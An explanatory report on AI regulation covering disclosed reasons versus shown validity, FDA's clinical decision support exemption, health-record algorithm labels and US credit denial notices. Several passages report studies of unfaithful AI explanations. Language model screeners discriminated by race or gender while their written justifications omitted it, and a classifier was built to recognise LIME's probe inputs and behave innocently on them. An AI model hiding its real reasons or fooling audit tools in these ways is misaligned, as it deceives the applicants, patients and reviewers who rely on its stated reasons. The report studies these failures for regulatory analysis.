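# Transparency versus validity in AI regulation: when disclosed reasons can be reviewed but are not shown to be correct

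## What it means to review a stated reason and to show it correct

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) can demand transparency, validity or both. A transparency rule requires the company or public body behind a system to disclose information such as its reasons for a decision, its data or its testing methods. A validity rule requires it to produce evidence that the system's output means what people take it to mean and is suitable for how they use it. Many of the rules governing the banks, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices that act on these outputs require disclosure, but far fewer require evidence of correctness. Someone who receives a reason can read it and dispute it, but it may still be a false account of what the system did, or an accurate account of bad reasoning.

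Reasons are still worth having. An applicant who knows why they were refused can contest the refusal and point out that the decision-maker used an incorrect record. The voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), describes transparency as often necessary for redress. Officials who must explain a decision to an outsider also have less room to treat people arbitrarily.

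### The terms

*Disclosure* means making reasons, data or methods available to someone other than the system's developer or user. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party that protected it as intellectual property. They also warn that an organisation can disclose so much information, or present it so awkwardly, that nobody can use it.

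This report therefore uses a separate term, *reviewability*, for whether a given person can examine and contest a disclosed reason with the time, skill and access they have. Source code may be reviewable for an engineer with a free week but useless to an applicant rejected by the system. Cobbe and colleagues apply the word more widely, to the whole process of automated decision-making, from buying the system to auditing it. They want records at every stage that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the reviewer. They take the idea from English administrative law, where judges ask whether an official followed a proper process and, with exceptions such as discrimination, generally do not consider whether the outcome was right, so a bad decision can pass review.

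An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents what the system did to reach its output. This matters because many systems are *black boxes*, meaning that the person who must rely on the output, or challenge it, cannot follow the path from input to output. Developers often respond with a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the output. A common type is the *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of responsibility for the output. The widely used tool LIME, for example, feeds the system many altered copies of one case, fits a simple model to the answers, and reads the shares off that model. Because the result is an approximation, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness comes in degrees. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) add in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating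 Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness matters most when someone uses the explanation as evidence of why a model behaved as it did, but that the mathematical tests for it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

*Output accuracy* is how often a system's outputs match the recorded truth. That record may be a manager's rating or an arrest, and how it was made affects what it shows. *Validity* is whether evidence supports the meaning someone gives an output and the use they make of it, and *validation* is testing meant to establish accuracy or validity for a stated use. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that accuracy and validity can each occur without the other: a prediction can come true although the grounds for it were poor, and an event with a well-founded forecast of a 90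 per cent chance will sometimes not happen.

NIST drew some of these lines in 2021. In a report for the institute, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what a system must do to count as explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its workings.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipient can understand them.
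- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough. A classifier of birds that receives a picture of an apple should answer that it finds no bird.

Phillips and colleagues state that a system can meet the explanation principle with an explanation that is wrong, uninformative or unintelligible. They also separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, meaning whether the output was right, and note that researchers had standard measures for decision accuracy but were still developing them for explanation accuracy. The principles match disclosure, reviewability and faithfulness fairly closely. The knowledge limits principle also covers the part of validity that concerns conditions of use. But none of the four principles requires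 anyone to show that an output measures what its user believes it measures. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system that satisfies all four and still treat a forecast about job tenure as evidence of a character flaw.

### One hiring model in four versions

Mukundan and colleagues base their argument on such an employer. A model uses people's education and employment history to predict whether they will still be in the job after a year. It has predicted well for the firm's past recruits. Managers take a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, and the firm proposes to reject low scorers automatically. Small changes to this case can show the difference between reviewing a stated reason and showing it correct.

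Suppose the firm sends each rejected applicant a readable but unfaithful reason. The letter cites two short spells in earlier jobs, but the applicant's postcode is what lowered the score. The applicant can check the dates, find an error and have it corrected, and the score will hardly change. The firm has disclosed a reason that can be reviewed, but the review examines the job history instead of the postcode.

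Something close to this happened when researchers tested language models, the systems behind chatbots, as screeners of job candidates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), models wrote out a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that precedes the final answer, before deciding whom to interview. When the prompts included realistic context, such as the names of actual companies, interview rates differed by race or gender. The researchers searched the written justifications by keyword and also had a leading model analyse them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. Because this evidence is statistical, it shows an omission across the justifications as a whole but does not identify which candidates lost an interview because of their race or gender. A candidate who saw only their own letter could not have noticed the omission.

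Reading more carefully would not have helped. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems, and argue that human judges can assess only plausibility: anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Nor does usefulness settle the matter. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and would make better decisions with a tool whose every statement about the model was false. A developer can also deceive on purpose. Phillips and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploits the way LIME works: its altered copies differ slightly from real cases, so a developer can build a biased classifier that recognises the copies and handles them innocently.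 The tool then gives a fair description of behaviour that no applicant will ever meet. (Human reasons are a poor yardstick here, incidentally. In experiments on "choice blindness", which the same report reviews, people explained selections that they had never made.)

Reasons can also be faithful while the inference drawn from them is invalid. Suppose the firm replaces its model with a points table whose total any applicant can recompute, and the letter states exactly how many points were deducted for each entry. The letter then adds that the total indicates a lack of diligence. Every statement about the computation is true. But how long people stay in a job also reflects working conditions and the other jobs open to them, so the total does not establish what the firm says about the applicant. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that source code, model parameters and feature attributions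 help explain how an output was produced but leave open what it shows about the world. An applicant may find this letter harder to contest than the unfaithful one, because every statement that can be checked is true.

A faithful explanation can also accompany a plainly wrong forecast. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Plausible to Actionable* about language models that explain their own answers. They cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was incorrect. They worry that fluent explanations may increase *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system.

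In the third version, the forecast is accurate but the applicant is told only "declined". There is a case for using such a system. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a randomised trial can show that a system improves an outcome even if nobody can fully explain how it works, and a patient might sensibly prefer a tested black box to an untested checklist. But the applicant has nothing to contest, and outsiders cannot tell whether the firm's accuracy figure applies to people like this one. NIST notes that a transparent system is "not necessarily" accurate or fair, but also that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is. The diligence reading is no better supported in this version, because accurately predicting who leaves provides no evidence about why they leave.

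To put everything in order, the firm has to withdraw the word "diligence" from its letters and its guidance to managers, and claim only to forecast one-year retention for a named type of job. It has to test that forecast on the kind of people who now apply. It also has to show why retention is a relevant and permissible ground for selection, and that selecting by the score improves recruitment, which the score's accuracy alone does not establish. It sends applicants the reasons that affected their scores, in words they can follow. An applicant who needs to explain a career break can give evidence to a reviewer who has the power to disregard the score. All this costs the firm far more than sending a letter. The forecast for any one person may still turn out wrong, but that alone would not make it invalid.

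### Construct, internal and external validity

The proof required of the firm in that last version falls under three headings, which Mukundan and colleagues take from measurement theory. *Construct validity* is whether the system assesses the property that its owner says it assesses. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the risk framework, recommends the same check and lists "hireability" and honesty among the things that developers cannot observe directly and so replace with proxies. The playbook is voluntary, and NIST is revising the framework behind it. In the retention case, construct validity fails at once if the firm claims to assess diligence, but it may hold if the claim is about retention, provided that the firm has defined the term and separated resignations from dismissals.

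*Internal validity* concerns the relationship that someone asserts within the setting studied. Researchers usually reserve the phrase for claims of cause and effect. Mukundan and colleagues stretch it to cover any interpretation that hidden common causes, skewed selection or faulty measurement could undermine. They illustrate the danger with a standard result on omitted variables. Let $Y$ be the length of stay in the new job, $X_1$ the average length of a person's earlier jobs, and $X_2$ something the model leaves out, say reliable childcare. If the full relationship is

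$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the values of $X_1$ and $X_2$, then a regression on $X_1$ alone gives a slope $b_1$ that is off by

$$b_1 - \beta_1 = \beta_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)}.$$

In an invented example, childcare adds six months to a stay, and each extra year of average past tenure goes with a 20-percentage-point higher chance of having childcare. The model then overstates the effect of each year of past tenure by 1.2 months (6 × 0.2). This may not harm the forecast, since past tenure does go along with staying, but reading the result as a judgement of character treats a lack of childcare as a personal failing. Adding more variables does not always fix the problem, because some introduce bias of their own and each one requires collecting more personal data.

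*External validity* concerns whether the evidence holds for the people, period and working practices in which the system will operate. The firm knows how long its recruits stayed, but not how long the people it rejected would have stayed, so good predictions for past recruits do not establish how well the model will predict for all applicants.

Each of these three can fail on its own, and a high accuracy score does not rule out any of these failures. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test cases may even hide them, because the same quirk appears in both sets.

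### Two accounts of the same records

It might seem that enough openness would eventually settle what a low score means. Mukundan and colleagues argue that it cannot, and their argument concerns evidence rather than secrecy. Let $O$ stand for everything the firm can observe, including who left, and $Z$ for something it cannot observe, such as diligence. The records fix the distribution $p(o)$. An account of what lies behind them is a rule $q(z \mid o)$ that assigns probabilities to the hidden trait given the observations. Multiplying the two gives a complete joint picture of records and trait. To see what that picture implies for the records alone, add it up over every value the trait could take:

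$$\sum_z p(o)\,q(z \mid o) = p(o)\sum_z q(z \mid o) = p(o).$$

The last step holds because the probabilities in any such rule add up to one. So $q$ drops out, and all these pictures give exactly the same records.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 recruits with a certain background leave within the year. On one account, 36 of those 40 lacked diligence. On a rival account, only 4 lacked diligence and the other 36 left for better offers. Both accounts predict 40 leavers, so they fit the past cases equally well. They would still do so after the firm hired another million people, because the new records would be of the same kind. Publishing the model's code would not show which account is correct, since the code computes the chance of leaving and both accounts agree on that. Statisticians call the share of leavers who lacked diligence *non-identifiable*, meaning that no number of these observations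 can determine its true value.

With no restriction on $q$, the algebra holds for any hidden quantity, including ones that people measure well, so on its own it proves less than it may appear to. Showing that a stated reason is correct also requires excluding the rivals. Mukundan and colleagues themselves describe a case where this succeeds, in software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors have defined the condition clinically, it leaves visible signs in the eye, and specialists' gradings give the software a meaningful standard to match. No comparable link connects leaving a job with being lazy. More of the old data would not establish one, so the firm would need either new evidence, perhaps from exit interviews or direct tests of work, or a defensible assumption.

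Some uses of the forecast don't depend on which account is true. A firm can use it to budget for replacements under either account, but to reject a person as lazy, the firm needs one account to be true and the other false. Mukundan and colleagues propose that when the evidence leaves several possibilities open, regulators ask whether the proposed action would be justified under each of them.

### What to ask of each rule

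An applicant cannot prove that they have a trait that no available record reveals, so Mukundan and colleagues put the burden of justifying an inference on the institution that relies on it. They propose that the institution meet this burden in a document called the Validity Case. They derive the duty from *Puttaswamy*, the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, but this extends the ruling and is their own proposal. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) predict that where legislators demand explanations without setting scientific standards for them, compliance will become "box-ticking" and the public will feel safer than it is. They wrote before the European Union's AI Act was in force, and only practice under particular laws can confirm their forecast about incentives. Whether a given law invites that outcome depends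 on how it answers five questions.

- What must the developer or user disclose: a reason for one decision, a description of the system, test results, or the evidence behind an interpretation?
- To whom, and can that person review it with the time, skill and access they have?
- Must the stated reason be faithful, and does anyone test whether it is?
- Must the inference be valid for the use in question, or is it enough that the output is accurate, or merely that a reason exists?
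- Who bears the burden of proof when the parties disagree, and what happens to the decision if that party cannot meet it?

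## Medical software that clinicians can review: the US exemption

In the United States, medical software can avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because a clinician can review its reasons. The FDA regulates medical devices and has long counted software for diagnosing or treating disease as a device. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which narrowed the definition of a device. The Act excluded, among other things, some *clinical decision support*, meaning programs that help a doctor or nurse decide about a patient's care, such as by warning of drug interactions or ranking treatments.

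FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, sets out four criteria. A software function falls outside the definition only if all four are true of its intended purpose:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, whether about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
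3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

A developer whose product meets all four criteria can sell it without FDA clearance or approval. The FDA does not check beforehand whether the product's recommendations are right, or whether patients do better when clinicians follow them. Criteria 1 to 3 concern the software's inputs, outputs and users. Criterion 4 requires that clinicians be able to review the reasons for a recommendation. This makes the missing check seem tolerable, because a clinician who can see why a program recommends a drug should be able to catch a bad recommendation.

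Device status does not guarantee much proof either, so the contrast with exempt software is limited. Some devices are exempt from premarket review, and others reach the market through a notification to FDA instead of a full approval. Still, FDA can demand evidence about a device, and it has given up that power over software exempt from device regulation.

Criterion 4 also requires the developer to intend that clinicians be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations, but the Act sets no test of whether they actually do. Developers first judge for themselves whether their products qualify. They can ask FDA for a determination if they are unsure, and FDA can treat a function as a device if it later finds that the function fails a criterion. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring a qualifying function back under the device definition if the Secretary finds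 that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This requires an order issued after notice and public comment.

### The guidance of January 2026

FDA published its first final interpretation of the criteria in September 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute and held back new products. The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. It presented the revision as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Danzis and Dworkin, two lawyers at Covington, judged the changes more measured than some people had expected (*What FDA Guidance Means For The Future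 Of Health Software*, 2026).

The guidance binds neither FDA nor developers. A developer can satisfy criterion 4 in some other way, provided that a clinician can still independently review the basis of the recommendations. What FDA recommends is that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, the intended professional user and the intended patients;
- the medical information that the software needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have;
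- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical validation studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, together with what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted values.

The third item recommends that developers describe how the algorithm was validated. FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data resemble their own patients, and whether there are groups in which the algorithm is untested or performs erratically. The item sets no minimum performance, so a developer that candidly reports a mediocre result has followed the recommendation. FDA may not always expect a validation study either. In one of its examples, a tool that uses the daily step counts of people with chronic lung disease, the summary for clinicians covers "any validation studies, as appropriate".

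Most of this was already in the 2022 version. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online meeting held that March, FDA officials said the recommendations under criterion 4 had not fundamentally changed. They had added advice to explain the underlying sources in plain language and to put the information that matters most for the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader. This advice addresses Cobbe and colleagues' concern that disclosures can contain too much information to be useful. The larger changes concern urgency, single answers and the kind of information that software may use.

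FDA previously considered urgency under criterion 3, and now considers it only under criterion 4. A tool for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. FDA is concerned about automation bias, in which clinicians may follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no prompt appeared (an error of omission). Both errors are more likely when there is no time to consider other information. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore remains a device. So does a forecast of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, though FDA will leave alone a similar calculator for future risk in general. Aneesh Deoras, one of the officials at the March meeting, added that a forecast of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail.

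FDA reads criterion 3 as covering options for a clinician to consider, so a program that gives one specific answer fails it and is a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, FDA now offers *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the law's requirements. The examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic, and Deoras confirmed that a single risk score can qualify. A single answer is harder for a clinician to review than a list of options, because the clinician has to think of the alternatives unaided. Whether only one option is appropriate is also a medical question, and FDA describes no procedure that a developer must follow to settle it in advance.

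Criterion 2 does require some evidence of validity. FDA accepts patient information as an input if "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and textbooks, support its relevance to care. Studies and guidelines that the software draws on should have been independently checked for accuracy and reliability. For example, FDA will not oversee the heart-risk calculator when it uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a standard blood test. If the developer adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation, the calculator becomes a device that FDA intends to oversee. A developer therefore cannot add an input just because it correlates with the outcome. But each input may have solid evidence behind it even though nobody has tested, in a new hospital, the formula that combines the inputs.

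### Kidney failure, chemotherapy and mammograms

FDA illustrates criterion 4 with a program for non-urgent use in end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys have permanently failed. The program takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record and applies practice guidelines to list treatment options. The labelling identifies the users, patients and inputs, and describes in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The clinician can see which guidelines the program applies, and those guidelines describe the studies they are based on. For each patient, the output describes how their details match the guideline's criteria and flags any expected information missing from the record.

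Suppose the program lists peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter, for a woman who had abdominal surgery a month ago at another hospital. Her kidney specialist sees which criteria the program matched and that it did not have her surgical history, and crosses the option off. Congress hoped review would work this way. The specialist could have done the matching by hand, and the rules come from a professional body instead of the developer. If the program does what its label describes, the stated reason is also faithful, because the program only matches criteria.

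Even here the specialist does not establish that the guideline is right, because nobody re-examines the trials behind it during an appointment. The specialist trusts that other experts have done so, and whatever evidence of validity exists comes from their work. One clinician also cannot easily detect a fault that makes the software misread one record in two hundred, since each misread record looks like an isolated slip. Finding such a fault requires testing many records at once.

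Two of FDA's other examples differ mainly in what the clinician can read. Both programs rank approved treatments by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy program meets criterion 4 because it supplies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. The depression program fails because the clinician cannot get the full reports or see which studies most closely match the patient. FDA does not suggest that the depression rankings are less accurate.

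In FDA's mammography example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer reports summary performance, measured against the cancers that doctors later detected. The program still fails criterion 4, because the label does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives no details about whether the validation data were independent of the development data, and does not show which variables most influenced a recommendation. If the missing facts are favorable, the developer could fix these gaps by writing a better label and adding an explanation to the output, without changing the algorithm. The software would then no longer be subject to FDA oversight. For a complex model, the list of influential variables would probably be a feature attribution, and the guidance contains no test of whether such an explanation is faithful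 to the model.

### A language model that writes its own rationale

A large language model could take the kidney program's place, read the whole record, recommend a treatment and write a paragraph of reasons. There is no separate test for such models. When someone at the March meeting asked how criterion 4 applies to them, Deoras answered that software built on one may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables the clinician to review the basis of the recommendations, and referred developers to the general advice in the guidance.

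A company selling a dedicated kidney tool can follow some parts of that advice better than others. It can state the tool's intended use and patients. It can also list what the model received, though listing the contents of a record does not show which parts mattered. The description of the training data will be of little use, because no specialist can tell from "a large collection of text" whether the data represent the patients in one clinic. Specialists would have to rely mostly on the validation results, which would have to come from the current version of the model. The language model does best on the patient-specific part, because it can write a clear account of how this woman's laboratory values meet the guideline, which the mammography algorithm lacked.

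When the guideline points to one answer, a defender of the exemption has a strong argument that it hardly matters whether this account is faithful, because the specialist can check the recommendation against the guideline and the patient's record. But several treatments are often defensible for the same patient, and the rationale may omit the factor that decided between them. The written justifications in the hiring experiments omitted race and gender in this way, and direct measurements of chains of thought have found similar omissions. A kidney model that steered some patients away from transplants for an omitted reason such as race could still write a sound case for dialysis every time, so a specialist reviewing any one case would find nothing wrong with it.

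The requirement to use accepted sources could limit such a product. In one example, FDA says it would continue to oversee a tool for drafting radiology reports if it based a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A model that works only from a named set of guidelines meets this condition better than one that answers from its general training. The guidance does not settle whether training text counts as information on which a recommendation relies.

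General-purpose chatbots raise a different difficulty, because they have no single intended use. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* that GPT-4 and Llama-3, when prompted, readily gave the kind of advice that FDA regulates as a device function. They did so across a range of scenarios, including emergencies, though neither had FDA authorisation for decision support. Much stronger models have since replaced these two, but greater ability does not limit a model to one purpose. The maker of a general chatbot can say that it intends no medical use, in which case perhaps nobody will ever apply criterion 4 to the product. If the maker intends it to advise patients directly, the exemption does not apply, because criterion 3 covers only recommendations to professionals.

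### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

The exemption assumes that clinicians who can see the basis of bad advice will reject it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed some cases without AI predictions and six with them. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

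Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the damage done by the biased model by about 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes no benefit, and even at its upper end clinicians would do worse than if they had worked alone.

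These figures also show why a clinician needs to know how often a tool is wrong. Let $g$ be the gain from standard predictions, $l$ the loss from biased ones, and $p$ the share of cases in which the prediction is biased. On average the tool does neither good nor harm when

$$g(1-p) = l\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

Without explanations, this gives 2.9 / 14.2, or about 20 per cent. With explanations, it gives 4.4 / 13.5, or about 33 per cent. The estimates are too imprecise to rely on the difference, but the calculation shows that the result depends on $p$. A reviewer cannot learn $p$ by looking at one case at a time, because estimating it requires validation on many cases.

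The study is evidence about how people respond to explained advice, but only indirectly about exempt products. Software that analyses X-rays fails criterion 1, so it is a device however well its advice is explained. A heat map is also a much poorer explanation than the package that FDA recommends.

The format of an explanation can help physicians use correct AI advice without evidently helping them reject wrong advice. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some explanations marked the relevant place on the image, while others showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked images were right 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for those who saw comparison cases. When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw the marked images were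 right 23.6 per cent of the time, against 26.1 per cent for those who saw comparison cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, comes closer to the software that the exemption covers, because its advice was text about written cases. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases. Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning at 84.9 per cent with error-free advice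 and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7).

Twelve minutes per case is not an emergency, so FDA's exclusion of urgent uses would not have protected these doctors. But the trial was small. It also had no group working without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit the other group got from good advice. The trial shows that trained doctors miss errors in fluent text, but it did not compare advice with and without reasons, so it does not show whether reasons make them miss more or fewer.

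People do overrule AI when their job is to review its decisions. In 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, was piloting AI-assisted decisions on whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and that 84 per cent were approved after clinicians' review. The reviewers thus reversed roughly 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved. These figures do not show whether the AI or the reviewers were right, and the pilot concerns payment rather than diagnosis. The reviewers' task also differed from that of a doctor in a clinic, who sees a suggestion in passing and has no duty to work through the case again.

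None of these studies gave clinicians everything that FDA recommends under criterion 4, so a thorough label might do better than a heat map or a chatbot's paragraph. The exemption currently relies on that possibility, but no one has to demonstrate it. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the criterion, but Deoras said in March that the agency had no specific recommendations on what testing would suffice.

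### Software as a textbook

The case for the exemption is that doctors already rely on textbooks, which FDA does not test and is not expected to. They are trained to judge whether the advice suits a particular patient. Software that finds the same advice faster adds little risk, and it may prevent mistakes by doctors who would not otherwise have looked it up. If a regulator had to review every guideline update first, clinicians might end up using older advice.

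This argument is persuasive for the kidney program, which is close to a searchable guideline, but less so for a model that learned its weights from 100,000 cases. Thousands of specialists read the same textbook, so someone is likely to spot an error and publish a correction, but only one clinician may ever see a recommendation written for one patient. A textbook also leaves the reader to apply its general advice to the patient. Software does this itself and gives the clinician a conclusion, which automation bias may lead them to accept too readily.

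In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticise the explanations themselves. They distinguish models whose workings a person can follow directly from black boxes to which a developer adds a post-hoc explanation. They argue that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations that give readers an ersatz understanding and are unlikely to make anyone more accountable. They want regulators such as the FDA to focus on evidence that a system is safe and effective, including clinical trials where appropriate, rather than insist on explanations.

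The central question in this disagreement is whether a clinician can check the advice without trusting the explanation. Clinicians can do this with the kidney program, so the criticism hardly applies to it. A list of the mammography algorithm's influential variables shows them what to look at, but they still can't check the advice, because it depends on weights that only outcome data can test. Both programs can meet Criterion 4 with a full enough label, since the criterion doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

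### The disappearing label in health records

Another federal rule has covered part of this gap, though it is about to lapse. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data behind it, how it was validated, how well it performs, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. The administration that introduced the rule wanted clinical users to be able to assess algorithms for validity, effectiveness and safety, among other things, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS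 finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The department said more than 96 per cent of hospitals used certified software.

Like criterion 4, this required disclosure of evidence but set no standard that the evidence had to meet. But it applied whether or not a tool was a device, and it was a condition of certification, whereas FDA's list is only a recommendation.

In October 2026 ONC issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes both the source attributes for predictive tools and the risk-management requirement. Developers will also no longer have to keep reviewing and updating this material (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO,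 the government's audit office. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the agency originally proposed to abolish 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It abolished only 14, but still removed the source attributes as proposed.

ONC proposed the removal on the grounds that the information had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, Nonalgorithmic reports, ONC added that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software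 and oversee its safety, not clinicians at the bedside.

The appeal to FDA works for a sepsis alarm, which FDA regulates as a device, but not for exempt software, which FDA leaves unregulated on the ground that clinicians can review its basis. If clinicians rarely open a description of how a tool works and how well it performs, that is also a problem for criterion 4, since much of what FDA recommends under it is the same kind of description. Given the commenters' point, such a label may be more useful to a hospital committee, which has time to read a validation study and can compare the vendor's figures with the tool's record across many patients. No clinician can make that comparison from a single case. After 28 December, a hospital that wants this information for an exempt tool will generally have to require it in the purchase contract and monitor the tool's performance itself.

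## Reasons for credit denial in the United States

Unlike the medical exemption, American credit law requires the stated reasons to be faithful to the decision. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the reasons it actually used, but it does not have to show the applicant that those reasons are good ones.

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and in 1976 gave applicants who are denied credit the right to know the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implements the Act through Regulation B. A lender that denies credit must notify the applicant within 30 days after the application is complete, in a letter that lawyers call an *adverse action notice*. The letter must either state the reasons or say that the applicant has a right to ask for them. The duty also covers refusals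 to raise a credit limit and some unfavourable changes to existing accounts.

### What the notice must contain

Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If a loan officer made it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but fails the officer's review, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the same facts were used in both stages. The CFPB does not fix the number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

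The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But it must name the real factor, even when the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example of such a factor.

Suppose a woman receives a notice that lists the age of her car as a reason for denying her credit. She can check whether the lender has the right year for the car, but she cannot tell from the notice how much its age counted or whether people with old cars default more often. A lender whose model found a link between car age and default by chance in a small sample could send the same notice as a lender with twenty years of evidence.

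The rule serves both purposes Congress had in requiring reasons. Legislators expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and they wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and to correct mistakes, as Shanklin and colleagues recount. A false reason defeats both purposes, because a lender could cite an innocuous factor to hide a refusal based on race. An unsound reason does less damage. An applicant who learns that the lender considers the age of an applicant's car can buy a newer one, whether or not a car's age predicts anything.

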